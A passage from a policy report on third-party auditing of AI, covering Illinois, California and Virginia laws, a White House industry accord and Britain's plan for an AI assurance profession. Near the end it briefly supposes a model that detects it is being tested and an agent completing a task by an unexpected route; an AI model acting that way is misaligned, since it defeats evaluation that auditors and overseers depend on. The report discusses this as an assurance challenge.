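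A rival's framework might promise only "appropriate testing". If the rival asks each model ten easy questions before release, it gets a clean audit report. A reader comparing the two reports would probably trust the rival more, although the first developer ran much better tests. The audit also gives developers a reason to make their promises vague, because breaking its own framework can cost a developer $1 million.

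SB 315 only partly solves this problem. The framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds, so an auditor could object to a framework that contained only "appropriate testing". But the law doesn't specify how strict the thresholds must be. A developer can also weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The ban on misleading statements brings the audit closer to judging adequacy. If the developer wrote that its June model posed little risk while its own scientists thought the test far too easy, the statement could be misleading even though the developer had kept every promise. The auditor could discover this by comparing internal and public documents, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. However, the law excuses a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

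### California's registry of auditors

California's law on registering AI auditors, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), passed in September. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted definition covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only measured the triage tool's miss rate for a hospital would probably not have to register. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by a group that testified at hearings on the Californian bills, describes the law too broadly, as a ban on all unregistered AI audits.

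To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, the laws it audits against, the standards it uses and why it believes its methods work. It doesn't have to pass an exam or meet a minimum qualification. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must still assign a team with the right skills to each audit, but the agency doesn't have to check this before it issues a registration number.

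The auditor gives its report to the auditee, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The report must state the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, and whether the auditee followed its own safety rules. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. Where appropriate, it suggests ways to fix each fault, which auditors of ISO/IEC 42001 must not do. The auditor must keep its records for ten years.

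Auditors must not have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although ordinary fees are allowed. They cannot audit a system or control that they materially helped to design or run. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee in a significant role on the matter under audit. Staff cannot seek a job with the auditee while working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

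Both states protect whistleblowers, but at different organisations. The Illinois law covers developers' employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. AB 1405 covers auditors' employees, who may report their own firm's violations to the state. This could help expose an audit firm that approves whatever it receives, because its junior staff would know long before any customer did.

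The agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint, and can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to respond or correct the fault. Like New York's enforcement of its hiring law, this process depends on people knowing that something is wrong, and the clients of a lenient auditor have little reason to complain.

### Why accountants can follow their own rules

AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet its requirements for reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, including the AICPA's ethics code and attestation standards. Their reports must still address the subjects that the law requires, and they must register, keep records and follow the whistleblower rules like other auditors. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures and reports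 back.

This transfers institutions from one sector to another about as directly as a law can. California gets auditors who already have licences, an ethics code and a board that can discipline them, and accounting firms don't have to follow two overlapping sets of independence rules.

However, the exemption does more than avoid duplication. Accountants automatically satisfy the requirement that each team have any specialised expertise an audit needs. Their own code also requires competence, but neither that code nor the board's procedures were designed around language models. Accountants also automatically satisfy any further standards of independence or competence that the agency adopts later. If the agency in 2030 required AI auditors to wait a year before taking a job with a client, the rule would apply to a specialist AI firm but apparently not to an accounting firm doing the same audit.

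In the European platform audits, accountants were good at checking compliance against records but much weaker at auditing duties to assess risk, where they often accepted the platform's own criteria. This suggests the exemption will work for California's covered audits, which mostly concern internal controls and so suit accountants' methods. The exemption would be harder to defend if California later asked the same auditors to judge whether a model was safe.

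### Independent verification organisations

California's other law lets the Government Operations Agency designate some AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), based on their expertise in assessing the risks of AI and choosing how to measure them. By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide how organisations apply, what criteria they must meet and when they can lose the designation. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the enacted text.

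The criteria must consider expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the company being assessed. An IVO may charge market rates but cannot accept a fee that depends on its findings. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

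No company has to use an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. The July version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to publish two kinds of standard, one for meeting state law and one for going well beyond it. The enacted version has no commission and does not require the agency to write safety standards for AI systems. The agency will therefore recognise expert assessors and let them propose their own benchmarks and methods.

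The legislature also removed a legal protection for developers that used approved assessors. One early version gave developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their AI. A later version instead presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. If a patient sued the triage tool's supplier, the supplier could cite such an audit, but the court could still find the supplier careless.

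This is fairer to patients but weakens the incentive to hire an IVO. Some companies may still want one to reassure customers or insurers.

### Virginia's study

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, considering the risks of AI, the available ways to measure them, existing standards, other states' practice and the cost. The commission must examine licensing and which agency could run it only if it recommends a framework. The Transparency Coalition overstates this requirement by presenting the law as an order to recommend licensing legislation.

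The legislature added $25,000 to the commission's budget for the work, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That is one-twelfth of the lowest estimate for a basic audit of a frontier developer. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026 but does not appear to be public yet.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the accord's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

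Each company that signed the accord promised to introduce internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to review the findings. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

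Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by giving a team of specialists six months with its models and records, or by asking the consultants who designed its controls to spend a week confirming that the controls exist. AB 1405 would forbid the second arrangement in a covered audit, whereas SB 315 does not explicitly ban auditors from reviewing their own work and relies on general auditing standards to prevent it.

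Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of assessments. Although these would help firms like Desai's, which already meet such requirements in other fields, the gap in the accord is real.

### Proposals in Congress

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July. It would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and its full title includes "Independent Evaluation". It followed the Great American AI Act, a draft Obernolte released in June with Representative Lori Trahan. Congress has passed neither, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

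Illinois can designate federal rules as equivalent to its own if they require similar independent audits and incident reports. Developers can then follow the federal rules instead. The White House accord probably would not qualify because it imposes no requirements.

### What companies and campaigners want

OpenAI published its own federal plan on 2 June. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the plan would require government evaluation before release but would not let the government block a release. Officials would therefore learn about a dangerous model before the public could use it. The plan would also create a system of private assessors.

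Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop the launch of a frontier model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June essay in which Dario Amodei compares these models to aeroplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Amodei proposes compulsory third-party tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In 2024 Anthropic was more cautious and argued that nobody yet knew which standards would be appropriate, and that building a prototype was the way to find out.

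Anthropic's accompanying framework would require more of evaluators than SB 315 does. They would judge whether the developer's latest risk report is adequate, including the quality of its reasoning and whether its redactions were appropriate, and publish any disagreement with its estimate of the risk. Anthropic already works with METR on similar terms, so it would find such a law easier to meet than some of its rivals would.

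Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and supported Virginia's law, favours private verification. Fathom (2026) describes IVOs as independent, expert-led bodies that check whether AI systems meet safety standards. In July, McNerney gave the main argument for this approach, that outside experts can adapt to new technology more nimbly. But these experts would compete for clients, who may prefer whichever one has the easiest standard.

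Technology trade associations opposed the July version of SB 813. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, has argued in earlier debates against compulsory third-party audits of AI, mainly because the field lacks agreed auditing standards. It prefers that companies assess their own high-risk systems. This would avoid paying outsiders to apply unsettled criteria, but buyers would again have to rely on the supplier's own claims.

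The Center for Democracy and Technology fears that assessment could end up protecting AI companies more than people. This could have happened under SB 813's discarded presumption of reasonable care, because a company could have bought a lenient certificate and then used it in court against someone its product had injured.

### Whether to require audits before standards exist

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for gathering evidence, but few exist for deciding whether a frontier developer's safeguards are good enough. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly to give companies time to get standards that were still missing. Illinois has instead set a date, which gives auditors just under 18 months from the governor's signature to prepare.

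Mandatory audits can build auditing capacity, because a firm is more likely to train specialists in frontier safety if it knows that several companies must buy an audit every year. Auditors also discover what is missing from the rules by trying to apply them. In Europe, the platform audits exposed terms that the law had left vague, and the Commission's later guidelines addressed one of the weakest definitions that an auditor had accepted.

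The Illinois market will be small, though, since ten audits a year at about $1 million each would pay for perhaps a few dozen specialists. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without losing quality, and warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Under SB 315, an accounting firm could qualify by contracting a few technical experts, which would help ease the shortage but could leave those experts with little influence over the conclusions.

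Poor early audits can also do lasting damage. Once companies have paid for cheap reports and customers have accepted them, both have a reason to resist anything stricter. A standard alone would not have been enough, since New York's hiring law had a precise formula from the start and most employers still published nothing.

Illinois is probably right not to wait, because its auditors mainly compare what a developer did with what it promised, and they can do that without an agreed measure of safety. Readers would learn least from a report on a developer that promised little. Auditors could list each promise too vague to check, so that readers could see that a clean result meant very little. California requires auditors to report the limits of their work, but SB 315 does not mention vague promises.

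The Illinois emergency management agency will have an early chance to recommend such a change in the yearly report it must publish starting by 1 January 2029, which must include any amendments it recommends. By then it should have seen redacted versions of at least some of the first audits.

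## Britain's plan to build an AI assurance profession from other sectors' experience

Illinois will make frontier developers hire an auditor, and California will keep a register of auditors. The UK government has started instead with a September 2025 roadmap for creating an AI assurance profession, with a code of ethics, a skills framework and, later, certification. Nobody will have to hire its members. Much of the plan draws on other fields, especially cyber security and auditing, because adapting what they already have should be quicker than starting from nothing.

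### The roadmap's four barriers and three routes to quality

The government named four barriers to a good market in third-party AI assurance: quality, skills, information access and innovation. Buyers cannot easily judge the quality of assurance services. Assurance firms struggle to recruit people who understand machine learning, law and governance. Clients hold back information, sometimes to protect trade secrets and sometimes because they do not know what an assurer needs. Developers and assurers have few places to work together on new test methods, and investors have little reason to fund those methods.

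To raise quality, officials considered certifying people, certifying processes and accrediting firms. Suppose a small firm checks the hospital's triage tool for bias. Certifying people would give the firm's testers a recognised qualification or a place on a professional register. Certifying processes would give the firm a quality mark for its bias-testing method. To accredit the firm, UKAS would check that it was competent and impartial. The roadmap does not cover certifying AI products, such as the triage tool itself.

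The government thought the market was not ready for process certification. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost kept many firms out. Assurers combine methods differently for each client, and best practice is still changing, so a quality mark could suggest a consensus that does not exist. Accreditation was difficult too, because there were few standards to accredit firms against and the firms offered very different services.

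The remaining option was to certify people. A code of ethics can be written before technical standards are ready, and a tester's skills can be useful for many kinds of audit. The government also saw growing demand for professional recognition. But it thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, and suggested that certification might start with AI auditors, whose work is relatively mature.

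The choice was reasonable, but it rested largely on ruling out the alternatives. Accreditation has since moved faster. UKAS accredited its first certifier of AI management systems in January 2026, and Singapore accredited five testing firms in October. Both schemes are narrow, which is probably why they could start so soon.

Certifying individuals also has limits. To check the triage tool properly, a firm might need a statistician, a machine-learning engineer, an emergency doctor and an expert in medical device law. It could employ all four, each with a certificate, and still give them only two days. Training seems to help, as the study of factory audits suggested, but a qualification does not change an auditor's reasons to please the client. Gujarat's auditors were unreliable even though they had to requalify regularly.

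### What Britain had produced by late 2026

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it. The other members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group.

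BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists five areas of work for the consortium: the skills framework, the code of ethics, guidance on information access, recommendations on data standards, and recommendations on how the profession should develop. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap appeared, and says that its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap. BCS would be a natural candidate to run such a register, so it has an interest in the outcome.

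| Barrier | Planned response | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Voluntary code of ethics and a registration process | In progress |
| Skills | Framework of skills and competencies | In progress |
| Information access | List of what assurers need for each type of work, then guidelines for clients | In progress |
| Innovation | £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund | Centre for AI Measurement launched |

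In late September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code, the skills framework and the information list as under way. Two months later, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) credited the consortium with driving work on the profession but named no finished product, and none appears to be public. The consortium has used half of its time and has until June 2027 to finish.

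The Centre for AI Measurement is separate from the consortium and is run by NPL, which maintains Britain's measurement standards. Find a Tender (2026), the government's contracts service, lists the Centre's four tasks: speeding up the creation of new testing tools, researching good practice and measures with a focus on highly capable AI, helping companies develop and validate assurance products, and sharing knowledge. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* puts the Centre's government funding at £10.5 million. If that money comes from the £11 million fund, the Centre receives nearly all of the fund, though it may pass some on to companies.

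The Centre for AI Measurement officially launched on 10 November 2026 (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*). It was still deciding what to do first. Until 9 October, it had been collecting evidence to help determine which testing problems to tackle (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). It does not appear to have published a finished test method.

The plan has also lost its original sponsor. In July 2026 the government merged the science and technology department, which wrote the roadmap, with the business department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). The new department seems to have kept the plan going, and one of its officials was due to speak at the Centre's launch.

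Information access may be the hardest barrier to remove by agreement. The consortium's list should stop honest clients from withholding information because they didn't know an assurer needed it, but it won't help with clients that have something to hide. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even the government's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so a private auditor with a new certificate will hardly be in a stronger position.

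### The argument for transfer

Officials, trade bodies and researchers have each made part of the case for learning from other sectors. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Assurance tasks recur across fields. Whether the subject is a set of accounts, a pacemaker or a chatbot, an assurer has to agree a scope, choose criteria, gather evidence, stay independent of the client and report the result.
2. People trained in these tasks already exist, and so do the institutions that teach, accredit and discipline them.
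3. Older industries have documented their failures, so AI assurers can avoid repeating them.
4. Adapting these people, institutions and lessons will therefore build capacity faster than starting afresh.

The conclusion also depends on the recurring tasks being the slowest part of the work. Suppose a country needs three years to set up training, registration and inspection, and six years to develop reliable tests for AI, and does both at once. If copying other professions cuts the three years to one, the country still waits six years for the complete system. It gains two extra years of assurance by well-organised people with poor tests, which is worth having but much less than the argument seems to imply.

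A new AI assurance profession can learn from older industries such as accounting and aviation, which have long experience of auditing but little of language models. Sectors that already use AI, such as finance and education, can also learn from one another. Their experience is short, but it involves the same technology and sometimes the same models.

### What older industries offer

The government explored borrowing from older industries two years before the roadmap. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) is a series by RTAU, then called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Its third part looks at certification in fields including aviation, health care, cyber security and sustainability. The first three lessons concern context, community and the balance between robustness and flexibility. The other three are that good schemes are transparent,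 adaptable and usable across borders, that they involve many kinds of people, and that they keep monitoring and revising what they measure.

Some sustainability schemes had little effect because consumers did not recognise them. Moderately interested companies may seek certification if it helps them commercially, but the least interested may need rules to make them do so. Britain's voluntary profession is therefore likely to reach careful companies first. In cyber security, more detailed certificates generally go out of date sooner, and AI assurers will find the same.

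RTAU describes these as features of effective schemes, but does not measure how effective the schemes were or check whether failed schemes had the same features. If many failed schemes were also transparent and adaptable, these features would not explain why others succeeded.

Research on auditors' skills by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, partly supports the premise that trained people already exist. The UK government, which worked with the institute on the research, reports that existing occupational standards include the skills that matter for AI auditing but do not explain which combination an auditor needs. Courses in cyber security, data science, internal audit and software engineering each teach part of the job, but no clear route connects them. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive and not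 practical enough.

The research also found that auditors who examine a company's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. All need to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector they work in, and must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. An experienced internal auditor could probably move into governance work fairly quickly, but would need much longer to learn to test a language model.

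The government's main model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which was set up partly because cyber security had no universal professional standards. The Council wrote one general standard of competence and commitment and defined specialisms within the field, so employers can see whether someone meets the standard and in which specialism. AI assurance could copy this structure almost unchanged, with specialisms such as governance audit and model testing. But cyber security was a much older field, with existing qualifications that the Council could organise. CISSP, a widely used international security qualification, dates from 1994, 27 years before the Council began work. The AI consortium has few existing qualifications to work with.

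### What sectors that use AI can share

techUK's *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025) makes the case for sharing between sectors. It covers justice and emergency services, finance, education, health and social care, and defence, and draws on a series of events in June 2025. techUK found a lot of expertise that was not specific to one sector, but each sector's risks, rules and duties affected how people applied it. It recommends building on established practices instead of inventing new frameworks, adapting them to each sector, and setting up formal ways to share lessons, including joint pilots.

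Sharing could matter most for sectors with little money. According to techUK, health and defence have more resources for AI pilots than education and justice. People also often can't switch to another provider if a public service's AI treats them badly. techUK's members build, sell and buy AI, so the association has an interest in a larger assurance market and in avoiding duplicate checks. The paper is good evidence of what practitioners think would help, but it doesn't test whether sharing improved assurance.

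Finance, which techUK presents as a sector that others could learn from, also shows the limits of copying another sector's methods. Banks commonly keep a list of the models they use and have a separate team check each one before and after it goes into use. A group of schools that wanted AI to mark essays could copy that procedure, but not the way a bank tests a model's predictions. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid the loan, so it can compare the prediction with what happened. Schools have no later outcome against which to check an essay's mark. They would need several teachers to mark a sample of essays independently, and would have to check how often the teachers agreed with one another before using their marks to test the AI.

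Defence and security is a harder sector to learn from because some of its work is secret. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, reports that several factors limit the supply of and demand for assurance. Some organisations in the sector adopted AI assurance early, while others have barely started. The experienced ones could help the rest, and other sectors too, but they may find it easier to share methods, or to let trained staff move to other employers, than to share results.

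Shared technology makes some tests easier to transfer between sectors than the essay example suggests, as the reusable security checks in Singapore's pilot showed. If the triage tool and a bank's chatbot run on the same language model, a new way of tricking that model is an urgent problem for both.

### Nine auditing regimes compared

Stein and colleagues made the most systematic comparison with older industries, to work out which AI audits public bodies should do themselves. They started with sectors that governments classify as critical infrastructure, kept those with especially fast innovation, measured by patents, and chose a typical product or security system in each. This gave them nine regimes to study. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, the risk of financial securities, and cyber security at nuclear plants, defence contractors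 and power grids. The ninth is the EU's system for auditing online platforms.

The researchers scored each regime on seven conditions: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be harmed, how much the public cares, how concentrated the market is, how hard claims are to verify, how sensitive the information is, and how specialised the auditors' skills must be. They used rough proxies for conditions that are hard to measure, such as the number of news results for public concern and salaries for specialised skills. They rated each condition low, medium or high, converted the ratings to 1, 2 or 3, and averaged them.

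Nuclear cyber security had the highest average, at about 2.7, followed by aircraft at 2.4 and medical software at 2.3. Company accounts and radio devices had the lowest, at 1.4. Public bodies tended to be more involved in auditing where the market was concentrated and the risks were more "critical", a term that combines harm to outsiders, uncertainty, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. Officials are heavily involved in every stage of checking aircraft. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and the public body supervises them.

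From this pattern, Stein and colleagues derive a rule with three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it.
2. If it is less critical, ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most efficiently. Private firms become more attractive when there are many audits to do and little sensitive information involved.
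3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match these needs.

Under this rule, a private firm could check whether a frontier developer follows its own risk procedures, or test its model with a standard set of questions. A public body should be directly involved in testing whether someone with deep access to the model could use it to build a biological weapon, because the risk is severe, the test is difficult and the results would be dangerous to publish.

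The rule describes how governments have divided the work and doesn't show which division works best. Stein and colleagues state that they did not measure how effective the regimes were or establish that critical risks cause public involvement. Following earlier theory, they assume that auditing mostly works well when the auditor suits the conditions. They also studied only nine cases, and their substitute measures can mislead. They classed accounting as a field with little uncertainty about its risks, partly on the basis of 106 pages of ISO standards, although bodies other than ISO write most accounting rules.

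The comparison also doesn't show where AI belongs. The researchers scored advanced AI at about 1.7 to 2.9, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and how the industry develops. The bottom of that range is close to the score for financial securities (1.5), and the top is above the score for nuclear cyber security. Someone who already thinks AI is very dangerous will conclude from the rule that public bodies should test it, while someone who doubts the danger can use the same rule to favour private firms.

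They also observe that in aviation, health care and several cyber security regimes, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information. This allowed them to write more standardised guidelines and, over time, leave more of the auditing to private firms. If AI follows the same path, direct testing by the state will help to create the private profession, so the AI Security Institute's lack of legal powers is a problem for the profession as well as for the institute.

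### Four objections to transfer

The most serious objection is that AI has no agreed standard to measure against. In *Getting the measure of AI*, NPL argues that measurement science can support AI as it supported safe aviation and pharmaceuticals. But while a laboratory can check any thermometer against water at its triple point, where ice, liquid and vapour coexist at 0.01°C, no reference model has a known amount of honesty or bias. The Centre for AI Measurement will therefore have to define such properties before it can measure them precisely, and some definitions, such as what counts as unfair, involve political choices that a laboratory cannot make.

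In other fields, laboratories take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends each of them the same sample and compares their answers. The Centre could similarly build an AI system with several planted faults, send it to ten assurers and count the faults each one found. This would show which assurers missed obvious problems, though not how safe any real system was.

AI products also change quickly, which is a strong objection to copying certificates that last for years. It is a weaker objection to training people, because a good tester can examine the next version too. Testers' skills still go out of date. Someone who learned to test chatbots in 2023 would need retraining to examine an agent that uses other software for hours without supervision. The profession will need continuing education from the start, and model testers will need to requalify frequently.

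A shortage of incident data is harder to overcome. Aviation became safer partly because investigators publish the causes of crashes and airlines share information about near misses. AI failures have no comparable record, and an assurer's report is usually confidential. techUK wants regulators of essential services such as energy and water to include AI incidents in their existing reporting systems. It also wants the government to map where these services use AI and who is responsible for it. Both steps are necessary because ten reported failures would be much more alarming among 20 systems than among 20,000.

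This also weakens the premise about documented failures. The PIP, Volkswagen and Enron cases show how companies mislead auditors and why auditors let them, but not which faults are common in language models.

Finally, older professions took decades to mature. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, but the United States did not set up an independent inspector of company auditors until 2002, after Enron's collapse. Much of that delay was avoidable, because legislators waited for a scandal before acting. A new profession can copy the resulting rules at once, but it will take longer to gain experience. An accountant may have seen hundreds of ordinary accounts before meeting a fraudulent set, whereas Singapore's whole scheme had supported tests of only 30 applications by May 2026.

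### What can move and what has to be new

Independence rules are the easiest to copy because they do not depend on what the auditor measures. Barring auditors from reviewing a chatbot they helped design makes as much sense as barring them from reviewing accounts they helped prepare. The same is true of making auditors wait before taking a job with a client and limiting the other services they can sell to clients.

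Record keeping transfers almost as well. An AI assurer needs to keep some unfamiliar items, including the exact version of the model, its settings and hidden instructions, every prompt and answer, and the rules for scoring them. As in accounting, the purpose is to let another professional retrace the work and challenge the conclusion.

If auditors keep good records, inspectors can check their work, as they do in accounting, even before experts agree on an acceptable miss rate for a tool like the hospital's. The consortium's list of first-year products does not include inspection. The planned code of ethics will cover independence and accountability, and a register might let the profession expel members who break the code, but someone has to read the auditors' files to find violations. Inspection is therefore the most useful practice Britain could borrow next.

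AI assurance needs largely new measures, test methods and expertise in models. Somebody must decide what counts as a failure when an agent completes its task by an unexpected route, and how to test a model that may detect that it is being tested. Older fields can contribute statistics and the practice of stating uncertainty, but they have not solved these problems. The people best placed to solve them often work for AI companies, which can pay much more than a small assurance firm or a government laboratory.

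Britain has divided the work along roughly these lines, with the consortium adapting what exists and the Centre developing what is missing. The consortium should finish its skills framework by June 2027, when the Centre will have been open for about seven months, so the consortium will have to list the skills testers need before anyone has settled on the tests. To handle this, it could keep the general duties stable and revise the technical requirements every year.

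### Whether transfer saves time

None of the works that make this case measures whether learning from other sectors builds capacity faster. RTAU describes what successful schemes have in common, techUK reports practitioners' views, and Stein and colleagues compare how regimes are organised. They make it plausible that learning from other sectors saves time, but they do not show how much time it saves or whether the resulting practitioners are competent.

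The EU may soon provide a way to find out, because both experienced notified bodies and newcomers can apply to assess AI. Researchers could record how long each group takes to be designated, then test both on the same systems with planted faults. The comparison would be imperfect, because the experienced bodies would also differ from the newcomers in size and money. Britain could run a cleaner test by giving one of those systems to accountants, security testers and machine-learning engineers before and after the same short course. The results would show which profession needs the least retraining, and the consortium could use them in its skills framework.
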